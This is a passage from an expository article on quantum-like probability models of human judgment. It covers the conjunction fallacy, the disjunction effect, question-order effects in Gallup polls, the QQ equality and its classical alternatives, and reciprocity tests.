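Experimenters can also influence the order. Someone who has just rated the unlikely event alone will probably start from that rating when rating the conjunction, in which case the model predicts no fallacy. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues tested this in 2003. Participants who rated the unlikely event first gave it an average of 0.14 and the conjunction 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who rated the conjunction first gave it an average of 0.26 and the unlikely event 0.18, and this difference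 was significant.

A simpler theory is that people average the two probabilities. An average lies between its parts, so this theory is also consistent with double errors being rare. The theories differ when the events exclude each other, because the average of the probabilities of "A" and "not A" is well above zero, while projecting onto "A" and then onto "not A" gives a probability of zero. Wolfe and Reyna found far fewer errors with mutually exclusive events, as the quantum-like model predicts. Averaging also leaves out any connection between the events. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, people readily commit the fallacy with "Mr F has had a heart attack and Mr F is over 55", but we would not expect them to if the second statement were about Mr G.

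The quantum-like model can produce the conjunction fallacy only if accepting the likelier event raises the probability of the other. In the two-dimensional version, accepting that Linda is a feminist raises the probability that she is a bank teller from 0.024 to 0.095. (That version also implies reciprocity, which experimenters have tested separately.) Fisk found in 2002 that a positive connection between the events generally makes the fallacy more common. But it is not obvious that people who commit it with Linda think being a feminist makes her more likely to be a bank teller, and researchers could ask them.

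### The sure-thing principle

Leonard Savage made the sure-thing principle part of decision theory in 1954. Under this principle, if you would choose an option after learning that some event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, you should choose it without knowing. Shafir and Tversky tested this in 1992 with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a typical version, defecting earns a player five more points whatever her opponent does. She gets 10 instead of 5 if the opponent defects, and 25 instead of 20 if the opponent cooperates.

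When players knew the opponent had defected, 3% cooperated, and when they knew the opponent had cooperated, 16% did. When they did not know what the opponent had done, 37% cooperated. This pattern, called the disjunction effect, appears to violate the law of total probability, which requires the third figure to be a weighted average of the other two, whatever the players expect of their opponents.

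Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern in a two-stage gamble, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. 69% of participants chose to play again after learning that they had won the first round, and 59% did after learning that they had lost. Only 36% did when they did not know the result. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* mentions another of their examples, in which people were more likely to book a holiday once they knew an exam result, whether they had passed or failed.

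Shafir and Tversky thought that people stop working through the consequences of their choices when they do not know which situation they are in. A player who knows the opponent's move has a clear reason to defect, but one who does not know it has to consider both possible moves to see that each gives a reason to defect. In Busemeyer and Bruza's reading, these two reasons cancel each other out.

### Two models side by side

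In *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2009) built a quantum-like model of the game and compared it with a classical Markov model. In a Markov model, the player is always in one definite state and switches between states at random, at fixed rates. The two models have the same four states, each combining the move she expects with the move she intends.

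A flat drawing like the one for Linda would not work here, because in two dimensions the probability of defecting against a cooperator must equal the probability of cooperating with a defector. Across four studies, these probabilities averaged 66% and 16%, respectively.

The player starts with no information. The Markov model gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4, and the quantum-like model gives each an amplitude of 1/2, which squares to the same probability.

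If the player learns that her opponent has defected, both models remove the two states in which she expects cooperation. The Markov model then raises the probabilities of the other two states to 1/2 each, and the quantum-like model raises their amplitudes to 1/√2 each. If she learns nothing, the probabilities and amplitudes stay the same.

**Payoffs.** Over time, the advantage of defecting pushes her towards that choice. In the Markov model, probability flows from the cooperating states to the defecting ones under the Kolmogorov equation. In the quantum-like model, the state vector turns towards defection under Schrödinger's equation, at a rate set by a matrix called the Hamiltonian. If μ measures the advantage of defecting, its probability starts at 1/2 and first peaks at

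1/2 + μ/(1 + μ²).

With μ = 0.51, this is 0.90. At this stage neither model produces a disjunction effect. "Expects defection and cooperates" and "expects cooperation and cooperates" are perpendicular axes, so the two routes to cooperation do not interfere. A player who does not know the opponent's move therefore cooperates at the average of the rates for the two known moves.

**Wishful thinking.** Pothos and Busemeyer then add a tendency for people to bring their beliefs into line with their actions, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance reduction. A player inclined to cooperate starts to expect the other player to cooperate. A second parameter, γ, sets the strength of this tendency, which acts at the same time as the payoffs. In the quantum-like model, amplitude now passes between the states for different expectations, so the two routes to each action, one through each expectation,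 can interfere.

The Markov model still fails. Its starting probabilities for a player without information are the average of those for a player who knows the opponent defected and those for a player who knows the opponent cooperated. The Kolmogorov equation preserves averages, so her final probability of cooperating is also the average of the other two. Pothos and Busemeyer prove that other starting probabilities would only change the weights in this average, and that no choice of rates or decision time would help as long as the same rates apply in all three conditions. *More Causes Less Effect* suggests that a more elaborate classical equation, with more parameters and other motives for the players, could probably reproduce the effect.

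With μ = 0.51 and γ = 2.09, the quantum-like model gives cooperation rates of 19%, 35% and 43%, compared with averages of 16%, 34% and 45% over the four studies. For the gamble, different values of the two parameters give 68%, 58% and 37%, very close to the observed rates. However, each fit uses two adjustable parameters to match three percentages, so it does not test the model much.

Under Schrödinger's equation the player's probabilities oscillate forever, so Pothos and Busemeyer also had to choose when she decides. They chose the first peak, which they take to be about two seconds into the task, arguing that players in such simple games decide as soon as one option looks better. Spreading the decision times around that moment changes the results only slightly.

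Oddly, with their parameter values, wishful thinking also affects players who know what the opponent did. By the time she chooses, a player who has learned that the opponent defected has a 0.39 probability of expecting cooperation.

### What the interference term cannot reach

The limit on the interference term causes a more serious problem. Suppose the player expects defection with probability w, and the cooperation rates in the two known conditions are p and q. The two amplitudes for cooperation then have sizes √(wp) and √((1 − w)q). The square of their sum is the cooperation rate when the opponent's move is unknown, and even if the amplitudes reinforce each other perfectly, it can't exceed p + q for any w. The same limit applies to a group whose members have different parameters, because it applies to each member.

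Pothos and Busemeyer list Shafir and Tversky's experiment and three later ones, by Croson, by Li and Taplin, and by Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in each.

| Study | Knew opponent defected | Knew opponent cooperated | Did not know | Upper limit in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 | 19 |
| Croson | 33 | 68 | 70 | 100 |
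| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 | 51 |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang | 9 | 16 | 34 | 25 |

The model cannot produce two of the four results, including the original one. It fits the average only because the cooperation rates in the other two studies are higher. A modeller could avoid this limit by supposing that news of the opponent's move does more than project the state vector. But the projection connects the three conditions, and without it the model would need some other principle to predict one from the others.

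The table also shows that the effect varies widely. In Croson's experiments, the rate for players who did not know the other player's move was only two points above the higher of the two rates for players who did. Most of her players also cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated, so they did not prefer defection in both cases and the sure-thing principle did not apply to their choice.

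Violations of the principle are not regularly reproduced in the two-stage gamble, although *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making* describes them that way. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner looked for the effect in such gambles in 2001 and did not find it. In their 2022 review, Pothos and Busemeyer cite a more recent study by Broekaert and colleagues, in which the size of the effect depended on the order of the known and unknown conditions. They present this as support for quantum-like models, which can predict order effects. This dependence on order also means that the figures of 69%, 59% and 36% do not describe a stable pattern in how people gamble.

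### Faces

Some of the uncertainty about these games concerns what the players expect, which nobody asked them. The experiment with faces avoids this problem because the participants categorized the faces themselves. They saw a face and decided whether to attack or withdraw. In one condition, they first said whether the face belonged to a "good guy" or a "bad guy".

In one set of results that Tull and Ozawa work through, participants who only had to choose an action attacked with probability 0.69. Among those who categorised the face first, the probability of saying "good guy" and attacking was 0.07, and the probability of saying "bad guy" and attacking was 0.52, so the total probability of attacking was 0.59. They attacked with probability 0.41 after saying "good guy" and 0.63 after saying "bad guy". Since 0.69 is higher than both, it can't be a weighted average of them, however people would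 have categorised the faces if nobody had asked.

In a two-dimensional model, the interference term has to supply the missing 0.10:

0.69 = 0.07 + 0.52 + 2√(0.07 × 0.52) cos φ.

The square root is about 0.191, so cos φ is 0.10/0.382, or 0.26, and φ is about 1.31 radians, or 75°. Tull and Ozawa print 1.31π, which must be a slip, since that angle would give an attack rate of about 0.38. A phase exists because the interference term of 0.10 is well below its maximum of 0.38. But the calculation uses the attack rate of 0.69 to find the phase, so it can't also predict that rate.

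The model does make one prediction that doesn't depend on the phase, which is that the probabilities of attacking after "good guy" and after "bad guy" add up to 1. "Attack" is an arrow of length 1, and the two categories are perpendicular axes. The probabilities are the squared lengths of the arrow's shadows on these axes, which must add up to 1. Here they are 0.41 and 0.63, which add up to 1.04. Rounding in the published figures could explain a difference this small.

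Those results were for narrow faces. Tull and Ozawa report that no phase fits the data for a second set, with wide faces. The averages for wide faces in Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook suggest a different problem. Participants attacked with probability 0.39 when they only had to act and about 0.37 when they categorised first, and a phase close to 90° would account for this small gap. But they attacked with probability 0.35 after "good guy" and 0.52 after "bad guy", and these add up to 0.87, which is too far below 1 to be explained by rounding.

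The four-dimensional model removes the requirement because it represents "attack" as a plane, which lets the probabilities of attack after the two categories vary separately. Wang and Busemeyer built such a model in 2016 from the task's payoffs and the same idea of cognitive dissonance used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It can fit the results for both sets of faces, but it cannot make the one prediction that the two-dimensional model made for every value of its phase.

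## Incompatible questions and the effect of their order

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore, his vice president, was. Half of them heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the question about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the joint answers of the people who said yes or no to both questions, in percent:

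| Clinton, Gore | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 48.99 | 56.25 |
| yes, no | 4.47 | 2.55 |
| no, yes | 17.67 | 19.91 |
| no, no | 28.86 | 21.30 |

Clinton did better when he came second, with 59% saying yes instead of 53%. Gore did worse, with 67% instead of 76%. (Other accounts of the poll give 50% and 57% for Clinton and 68% and 60% for Gore, presumably because they include people who had no opinion on one of the men.) The gap between the two was 23 points when each came first and 8 when each came second. Most of the change was between "yes, yes", which gained about 7 points when Gore came first, and "no, no", which lost about 8. It looks as if some people wanted to treat the two politicians alike and let the first one set the standard.

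### What the geometry predicts

Wang and Busemeyer illustrate the effect with a two-dimensional model. The axes for "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore" are 45° apart, and the state vector lies between them, about 33° from Clinton's and 12° from Gore's. Clinton therefore gets a yes from 70% of people when he comes first, and Gore from 96%. Any answer to the first question moves the vector onto one of that question's axes, which are all 45° from the axes of the other question, so whoever comes second gets 50% and the gap disappears. The model reproduces Gore's loss and the narrowing of the gap, but in it Clinton falls from 70% to 50%, whereas in the poll he rose.

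No choice of angles would make a two-dimensional model fit the poll. Any such model implies reciprocity, so people who say yes to Clinton should then say yes to Gore as often as people who say yes to Gore then say yes to Clinton. In the poll, 92% of those who said they trusted Clinton then said they trusted Gore, but only 74% of those who said they trusted Gore then said they trusted Clinton. A quantum model that fits must therefore represent at least some of the answers as planes or larger subspaces, for which reciprocity need not hold.

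In a space of any size, Wang and Busemeyer show that the change in Clinton's share when he comes second is

2 Pr(yes to Gore, then yes to Clinton) − 2θ√(Pr(yes to Clinton) × Pr(yes to Gore)),

where the two probabilities under the root are those for each question asked first. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and measures how similar the state vector's shadows on the two "yes" answers are. Nothing in the theory fixes θ in advance. A researcher has to calculate it from the order effect, so the model does not predict whether Clinton will gain or lose. But the formula for Gore contains the same θ. Clinton's change gives a θ of 0.840 and Gore's gives 0.842. The close agreement is one way of seeing a prediction that has no adjustable quantities in it at all.

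### Deriving the QQ equality

The prediction is that the probability of giving the same answer to both questions does not depend on their order. Let C and G be the projectors for "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore", and let I be the identity operator, which leaves every vector unchanged. The projectors for "no" are then I − C and I − G, because a vector's projection onto "no" is what remains after subtracting its projection onto "yes".

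The probability of yes to Clinton and then yes to Gore is ‖GCψ‖². A squared length is the inner product of a vector with itself, written with angle brackets. Projectors can move from one side of an inner product to the other, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so GG = G. Therefore

‖GCψ‖² = ⟨GCψ, GCψ⟩ = ⟨ψ, CGGCψ⟩ = ⟨ψ, CGCψ⟩.

The operator for "yes, yes" is thus CGC. By the same steps, the operator for "no, no" is

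(I − C)(I − G)(I − C)
= (I − C) − (I − C)G(I − C)
= I − C − G + CG + GC − CGC.

Adding the two makes CGC cancel, which leaves the operator for giving the same answer twice:

I − C − G + CG + GC.

Exchanging C and G does not change this expression, so asking about Gore first gives the same probability. The probability of giving two different answers is 1 minus this probability, so it does not depend on the order either.

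The derivation does not depend on the state vector, the angles or the number of dimensions, which a modeller would normally adjust. In the earlier example about job security and happiness, "secure and happy" was three times as probable in one order as in the other, yet the probabilities of the two matching pairs of answers add up to 12/16 in both orders. Gerd Niestegge had derived the same property in 2008 while studying the axioms of quantum theory.

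In the Gallup poll, 77.9% of respondents gave the same answer to both questions when the Clinton question came first, and 77.5% did when the Gore question came first. The difference between the unrounded figures is 0.3 percentage points.

### The tests

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on four Gallup polls and two experiments of their own. Their main statistic, z, compares the share of people who answered the two questions differently in one order with the share who did so in the other order. A value beyond ±1.96 would count as a significant departure from the equality. They also fitted all eight joint probabilities with and without the equality as a constraint, and reached the same conclusion for every data set.

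| Questions | Change in yes when asked second (points) | Different answers in each order (%) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton; Gore | +5.3; −9.5 | 22.1; 22.5 | −0.11 |
| Gingrich; Dole | −6.8; +2.7 | 40.3; 40.6 | −0.09 |
| White hostility; black hostility | +12.3; +9.9 | 17.9; 19.8 | −0.74 |
| Rose; Jackson | −12.3; −12.7 | 34.2; 19.0 | 5.30 |
| White hostility; black hostility (experiment) | +22.7; +15.4 | 35.3; 27.8 | 1.22 |
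| Affirmative action for minorities; for women (experiment) | +6.9; −5.4 | 20.3; 16.0 | 0.83 |

The poll on racial hostility is a more striking success than the one on Clinton and Gore. Gallup asked how many white people dislike blacks and how many black people dislike whites. An answer of "many" or "almost all" counts as "yes". When the question about whites came first, 16% said no about whites and yes about blacks, and 2% said the reverse. When the question about blacks came first, 6% said no about whites and yes about blacks, and 14% said the reverse. People tended to call whichever group came second more hostile. Despite these shifts, the total share who said yes about one group and no about the other changed only from 18% to 20%.

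The exception in the table is a poll on whether two baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. Before each question, the interviewer reminded people of the gambling charges against the player. The derivation assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second question, but in this poll the second reminder changed it too. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) represents each reminder as a rotation of the state vector. With these rotations, the difference between the two orders can in principle take any value from −1 to 1. Exempting the poll is reasonable, but its results had been published in 2002, so Wang and Busemeyer were explaining a known failure when they proposed the exemption.

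The two experiments are weaker evidence than their z values suggest. They had only about 110 people in each order, so the difference in the racial hostility experiment has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The observed difference of 7.6 points is compatible with no violation or a large one. For Clinton and Gore, the margin is 5 to 6 points.

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger test, covering 70 national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each and two laboratory experiments. According to the news service Inside Science, 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. The paper plots the change in "yes, yes" answers against the change in "no, no" answers for each data set. If the equality holds, a gain in one is an equal loss in the other, so the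 points should fall on a line through zero with a slope of −1, and they do cluster around it. Inside Science also reports that the pattern was absent when a third question came between the two, which supports the exemption for the baseball poll.

A single survey of this size has a margin of error of about 3 to 7 points if a quarter of people give different answers, so the strength of the evidence comes from the number of surveys. But many of the surveys were weak tests of the equality. *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (Costello and Watts, 2018) describes the measure of the overall order effect that Wang and colleagues used. It adds the sizes of the changes in "yes, yes" and "no, no", or in the two mixed answers if that total is larger. Only 17 of the 72 data sets scored above 0.1. In the other 55, the equality could not have failed by more than 10 points, because the violation cannot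 be larger than this score.

Yearsley and Trueblood tested a related equality in 2017, using estimates of probability instead of yes-or-no answers. Their participants judged how likely a candidate was to win a party's nomination in the 2016 US presidential race after learning the results of two primaries. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger*, people rated a candidate's chances higher when they heard about a loss and then a win than when they heard about the win first. Costello and Watts report that the related equality nevertheless held on average. On a Vanderbilt University web page, *The Quantum Question Equality*, Yearsley doubts that any such rule exists for more than two questions or for questions with more than two answers.

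### Why pooling does no harm

Pooling different people's answers causes trouble for quantum-like models of two questions in a row, but it does not affect the equality, because the equality only adds and subtracts probabilities. Suppose person i would give the same answer to both questions with probability sᵢ if the Clinton question came first. If the equality holds for her, the probability is also sᵢ if the Gore question comes first. The population average of sᵢ is then the same in both orders, even if every person has a different state vector and different projectors. The pollster only has to assign people to the two orders at random, so that both halves contain the same mix of people.

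For people who differ only in their states, this is a case of what Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) call the mixing law in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*. Under this law, the probability of two answers in a row, given a mixture of states, is the weighted average of the probabilities given each state.

So a clear failure in a well-run survey would show that at least some respondents violate the equality. Pooled data that satisfy the equality are weaker evidence that individual respondents satisfy it. If some people copied their first answer only when Clinton came first, and equally many similar people copied it only when Gore came first, the pooled data would satisfy the equality even though none of these people did.

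### Classical routes to the same equality

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the prediction is "not one derivable by any known cognitive constraints", and challenged others to find a classical model that makes it. A Bayesian model produces no order effects unless the modeller adds the order of the questions as another event, and then it allows any pattern. Wang and Busemeyer found that Markov models can produce order effects but do not generally satisfy the equality.

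Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, answered the challenge with what they call repeat-choice models. In a simple model of this kind, each person has a definite opinion on both questions, but with probability r she just repeats her first answer when the second question comes. If m is the share of people whose two opinions match, the probability of the same answer twice is

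r + (1 − r)m.

The order of the questions does not appear in this formula, so the equality holds for every value of r and m. Order effects still occur. Someone who trusts Gore but not Clinton, and who repeats her first answer, says "no, no" if Clinton comes first and "yes, yes" if Gore does. If 7 or 8% of respondents were like this, they would account for nearly all of the order effect in the Gallup poll.

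Kellen and colleagues report that, across all the surveys, their models do about as well as the quantum-like one. They also argue that researchers falsely reject some classical models because they fit them to pooled data as if all respondents were alike. They accept that the quantum-like account may not have this problem.

Simple repetition can't explain the poll on racial hostility, where the large shifts were between the two mixed answers. A model that Ozawa and Khrennikov published in 2021 can. Busemeyer and colleagues describe it in terms of three types of people, who all begin with a definite yes or no to both questions:

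- Type 0 people report their opinions and do not change them.
- Type 1 people change their opinion on the second question if it agrees with the answer they have just given.
- Type 2 people change it if it disagrees.

Whichever question comes first, a type 1 person always gives two different answers and a type 2 person always gives the same answer twice. A type 0 person gives the same answer twice only if her opinions matched to begin with. The total share of matching answers therefore can't depend on the order. Type 2 people explain the Clinton and Gore poll in the same way as the repeaters do. Type 1 people explain the other poll, because a type 1 person who thinks that few people in either group are hostile says no about whichever group she is asked about first and yes about the other.

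Ozawa and Khrennikov wrote their model in the language of quantum instruments and designed it to account for response replicability as well, but it does not require anyone to be in a superposition. Busemeyer and colleagues, one of whom first tested the equality on surveys, agree that the model yields the equality without any adjustable parameters. Its treatment of people is somewhat arbitrary, however, since it does not explain why anyone should be type 1 on one topic and type 2 on another. Tull and Ozawa count it as a classical model with disturbance, and they prove that such models can fit essentially any data from questions asked in sequence.

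### Noise and priming

In Costello and Watts's model, people judge how likely a statement is to be true by sampling memories and counting those that fit, but they sometimes misread one. Memories they have just counted stay active and so are more likely to be sampled for the next question. To apply the model to surveys, Costello and Watts assume that the chance of a person answering yes is proportional to how probable that person thinks the statement is.

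Let a and b be the probabilities of yes to questions A and B when each comes first. The derivation works if a yes to B raises the probability of yes to A by an amount K, and a no to B raises the probability of no to A by the same amount. The probability of the same answer twice is then

b(a + K) + (1 − b)(1 − a + K) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + K.

Exchanging a and b leaves this unchanged. K is also the same in both orders, because it depends on how strongly the two statements are associated, and that association is symmetric.

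This derives the equality from classical probability, but the model has trouble fitting the Clinton and Gore poll. Costello and Watts's formula for the order effect moves the answers to both questions by K in the same direction, whereas Clinton gained and Gore lost. The model also multiplies a and b, which makes a person's two answers independent apart from the priming. If all respondents had the same a and b, only 65% would give the same answer twice even with the largest K consistent with the poll, but 78% did. Letting a and b vary between respondents could fix this second problem and would preserve the equality.

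Costello and Watts also claim that their model has the advantage of predicting the direction and size of order effects. Across the 72 data sets, the order effect had a correlation of 0.41 with a measure of how closely the two questions were related, and the correlation was 0.71 in the 17 data sets with the largest effects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities increase with the share of people who say yes to B and then yes to A, so some of the correlation comes from how they are defined.

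Their better argument comes from experiments in which people estimated probabilities. Classical probability requires that

Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A or B),

and in these experiments the average estimates on the two sides differed by no more than 0.07. Yet the same people's estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" added up to 0.25 to 0.38 more than their estimate for A alone. The noise model predicts both results, because the errors from misread memories cancel in the first sum and accumulate in the second. A quantum-like model can make the second sum go wrong if people consider B before A, but then the first should go wrong by the same amount. This argument assumes that one quantum-like model has to cover both estimates and yes-or-no answers, as Pothos and Busemeyer's treatment of Linda and Wang and Busemeyer's treatment of surveys together suggest.

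### An order effect that is missing

The equality rules out one kind of order effect. Each order has four joint probabilities that add up to 1, so the two orders can differ in three independent ways. In a Bayesian model where asking changes nothing, all three differences are zero, whereas the equality requires only that one particular combination of them is zero. The Bayesian model therefore shares part of the equality's success, and the quantum-like model improves on it by allowing the other differences, which appear in the surveys.

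The classical alternatives share a kind of symmetry with the quantum-like model. In all of them, the first answer pulls the second towards it, or pushes it away, equally often in both orders. The equality could fail if some people repeated their answer about Gore when asked about Clinton, but never the other way round. Surveys in which it holds are good evidence that such one-sided influences are uncommon or cancel out in the population. This is a finding about how people answer questions, and a quantum-like model led psychologists to look for it. It does not show that respondents lacked definite opinions beforehand, since the repeaters and Ozawa and Khrennikov's three types all have them.

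Not all quantum-like models predict the equality. Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, show that it can fail for a more general class of quantum measurements, which includes noisy ones. The derivation relied on GG = G, which cannot be assumed for a noisy measurement. A clear violation between two consecutive questions would therefore have refuted the models that use projective measurement, but a modeller could still have switched to the more general kind.

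## Measurement and whether answering changes a state of mind

In quantum-like models, a person in a superposition has no answer to a question until someone asks it, and giving the answer puts her in a new state.

The first part has a precedent in social psychology, where researchers have argued that people construct many attitudes on the spot, out of whatever comes to mind when they hear the question. Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, take order effects as evidence for this, whereas survey researchers usually treat them as a nuisance. But the idea of constructed attitudes does not specify how probable each answer is, or what state the person is in afterwards. She could construct an attitude from definite memories, report it, and still have the same memories.

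The projection rule is much stricter. If a single line represents "yes", the rule moves the state of everyone who says yes onto that line. A respondent who barely leaned towards yes and one who was certain of it are then in the same state, so their next answers have the same probabilities.

### A choice that alters later confidence

In 2015 Kvam and colleagues used a task with moving dots to test whether answering a question changes a person's state of mind. Participants watched a display in which 2, 4, 8 or 16% of the dots moved together to the left or right. After half a second they heard a tone. In one condition they then decided which way the dots were moving, and in the other they only gave a response that the experimenters had fixed in advance. After a further delay, a second tone prompted them to rate their confidence on a scale from 0 (certainly left) to 100 (certainly right). *Markov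 versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* gives the delays as 0.05, 0.75 and 1.5 seconds, but *Hilbert space multidimensional modelling of continuous measurements* gives the shortest as 0.5 seconds.

In a Markov model, a person's confidence is always at one definite point on the scale and moves up or down as she watches the dots. When she chooses "left", she only reports that her confidence is currently below 50. If we pool the people who chose left with those who chose right, their later ratings should be distributed exactly like the ratings of people who made no choice. This holds for every Markov model, unless choosing changes how people process the dots that follow.

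In the quantum-like model, the state vector is spread over the whole scale, and choosing "left" removes the part above 50. Without a choice, both parts continue to develop and can interfere. The model implies that the effect of choosing on ratings takes time to appear. The choice and the rating are compatible at the moment of choosing because both concern positions on the same scale, so a rating given then would not differ between the conditions.

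The two conditions differed. According to *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory*, an earlier choice strengthened or weakened later confidence, depending on the delay. The paper also calls it somewhat artificial to treat a choice between two options and a rating on a continuous scale as measurements in the same space. The result is good evidence that choosing changes something, and the control condition makes it unlikely that pressing a button is enough to cause the change. But a classical model in which people attend differently to the dots after choosing could also produce a difference.

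### Ratings for oneself and for one's friends

Wang and Busemeyer compared the two kinds of model on ratings. They showed 131 students twelve public service announcements and asked how effective each one was "to you" and "to your friends", on a scale from 1 to 9 and in random order. When the question about themselves came first, the average ratings were 4.64 for themselves and 4.14 for their friends. When it came second, the averages were 4.11 for themselves and 3.88 for their friends, so the gap shrank from 0.50 to 0.23.

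Both models start in the middle of an internal scale with 99 steps and have five adjustable parameters, one of which allows for trials on which a student simply picked 5 twice. When the same parameters had to fit both orders, the quantum-like model accounted for 90% of the variation in the joint ratings and the Markov model for 54%. The Markov model reached 92% when it was fitted to either order alone.

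The reason seems to be how the models get from the first rating to the second. When people answered the question about themselves first, the two ratings were the same in 59% of the pairs. In the Markov model, the random walk for "friends" has to be wide enough to spread people from the middle over the whole scale when that question comes first. When the question comes second, the same walk starts from the first rating and carries people too far. The quantum-like model first undoes the movement for "self" and then applies the movement for "friends". The fitted movements are similar, so they nearly cancel, and the second rating stays close to the first.

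Wang and Busemeyer think that this return to a neutral starting point may be the model's main advantage, and they suggest adding a partial return to the Markov model. If that worked, the comparison would provide little evidence about superposition. The quantum-like model also largely misses the effect that motivated the study. It predicts gaps between self and friends of 0.11 and 0.08, but the observed gaps were 0.50 and 0.23. A model with a separate probability for every pair of ratings fits significantly better than either model.

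### Judging repeatedly

In a third experiment, people judge the same question repeatedly. Suppose that a juror starts out certain that a suspect is innocent, and that the evidence against him turns her state vector by 60°. If someone asks for her opinion only at the end, she says "innocent" with probability cos² 60°, or 1/4. If someone also asks her halfway, she says "innocent" with probability 3/4, and this answer returns the vector to its starting position. The second half of the evidence turns it by 30° again, so she says "innocent" both times with probability 9/16. With six evenly spaced judgements, she says "innocent" every time with probability 0.83. As the number of judgements grows, this probability approaches 1, and her opinion stops moving. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that an arrow in flight never moves.

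In a classical model where judging changes nothing, the probability of saying "innocent" every time can't exceed the probability of saying it at the end, however many judgements come in between, so its prediction is the opposite of the quantum model's.

Yearsley and Pothos tested this in 2016 with a fictional murder case. They reported that participants changed their minds more slowly when they had to judge the suspect more often. This again counts against models in which answering has no effect. However, people may stick to an opinion because they have already stated it, and a classical model can include that tendency.

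### Reciprocity

The experiments so far test whether answering changes the state. A test of reciprocity checks whether the state changes as the projection rule requires, at least when a single line represents each answer.

Let the unit vectors a and b stand for "yes to A" and "yes to B", and write p(b|a) for the probability of yes to B after yes to A. After yes to A the state vector lies along a, so the Born rule gives p(b|a) = |⟨b, a⟩|². After yes to B it lies along b, so p(a|b) = |⟨a, b⟩|². Exchanging the two vectors does not change the size of their inner product, and therefore

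p(b|a) = p(a|b).

With real numbers, both probabilities equal the squared cosine of the angle between the two lines, so they don't depend on the state before the first question. In a classical model where asking changes nothing, the two probabilities are equal only if yes to A is as common as yes to B, or if nobody says yes to both.

Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derive a stronger result. Reciprocity holds for the "no" answers too, and the probabilities of yes and no after any given answer add up to 1. So

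p(b|a) = 1 − p(not-b|a) = 1 − p(a|not-b) = p(not-a|not-b).

Applying reciprocity to the first and last terms gives what they call the Grand Reciprocity equations:

p(b|a) = p(a|b) = p(not-b|not-a) = p(not-a|not-b).

Four of the eight conditional probabilities should be equal, and the other four should be 1 minus that value, so a single number determines all eight. In the Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore, the four that should be equal are 92%, 74%, 62% and 89%.

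Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on the 72 data sets that Wang and colleagues had used for the QQ equality. For each data set, they made all six pairwise comparisons of the four probabilities and corrected for the number of comparisons. In 65 of the 72, at least one pair differed significantly, and the median number of significant differences was four. The other seven showed no detectable order effect, so no quantum-like model is needed for them. The equations also failed for an experiment by Conte and colleagues on ambiguous pictures, though it had only 52 and 64 participants in the two orders. That failure matters because Conte and colleagues had proposed only the simple kind of model, with one line for each answer.

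### Two groups that obey reciprocity

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that differences between people cannot explain these failures, because if reciprocity holds for each person, it also holds for the average over all of them. This is true if the average gives each person's p(b|a) equal weight. But a pollster can't calculate that average from one pair of answers per respondent. The pollster instead calculates the share of those who said yes to A who then said yes to B, which gives more weight to people who were more likely to say yes to A.

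Take two groups of people who all follow the two-dimensional model. In the first group, the lines for "yes to A" and "yes to B" are 30° apart, and everyone starts on the line for "yes to A". In the second group, the lines are 60° apart, and everyone starts on the line for "yes to B". The probability of a second yes after a first yes is 3/4 in the first group and 1/4 in the second, whichever question comes first. Suppose that 160 people from each group answer the questions in each order:

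| | Yes to A, asked first | Of these, yes to B | Yes to B, asked first | Of these, yes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 160 | 120 (75%) | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| Second group | 40 | 10 (25%) | 160 | 40 (25%) |
| Both | 200 | 130 (65%) | 280 | 130 (46%) |

Reciprocity holds exactly for every person but fails in the pooled data, where the two probabilities are 65% and 46%. The pooled probabilities of answering no to the second question after answering no to the first are even further apart, at 25% and 75%.

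So the failures in the surveys refute the simple model only if the angle between the two questions is the same for everyone. If people differ only in their state vectors, pooling their answers doesn't change the conditional probabilities, which depend only on the angle. But Americans probably don't all see the same connection between Clinton's honesty and Gore's.

### Answers with more than one dimension

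Most researchers in the field avoid the problem differently, by representing at least some answers as planes or larger subspaces. Suppose that a line represents "yes to A", a plane represents "yes to B", and the angle between them is 45°. After yes to A, the state vector lies on the line, and yes to B has probability 1/2. After yes to B, the vector can lie anywhere in the plane. If it lies at right angles to the line, yes to A has probability 0. Reciprocity no longer holds, and the probability of the second answer can depend on the state before the first.

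The two groups in the table are mathematically a case of this. If we put their two planes side by side in a four-dimensional space, "yes to A" becomes the plane spanned by the two groups' lines for "yes to A", and "yes to B" becomes the plane spanned by their lines for "yes to B". We therefore can't tell from pooled answers to two questions whether each person's answers need extra dimensions or whether people differ from one another.

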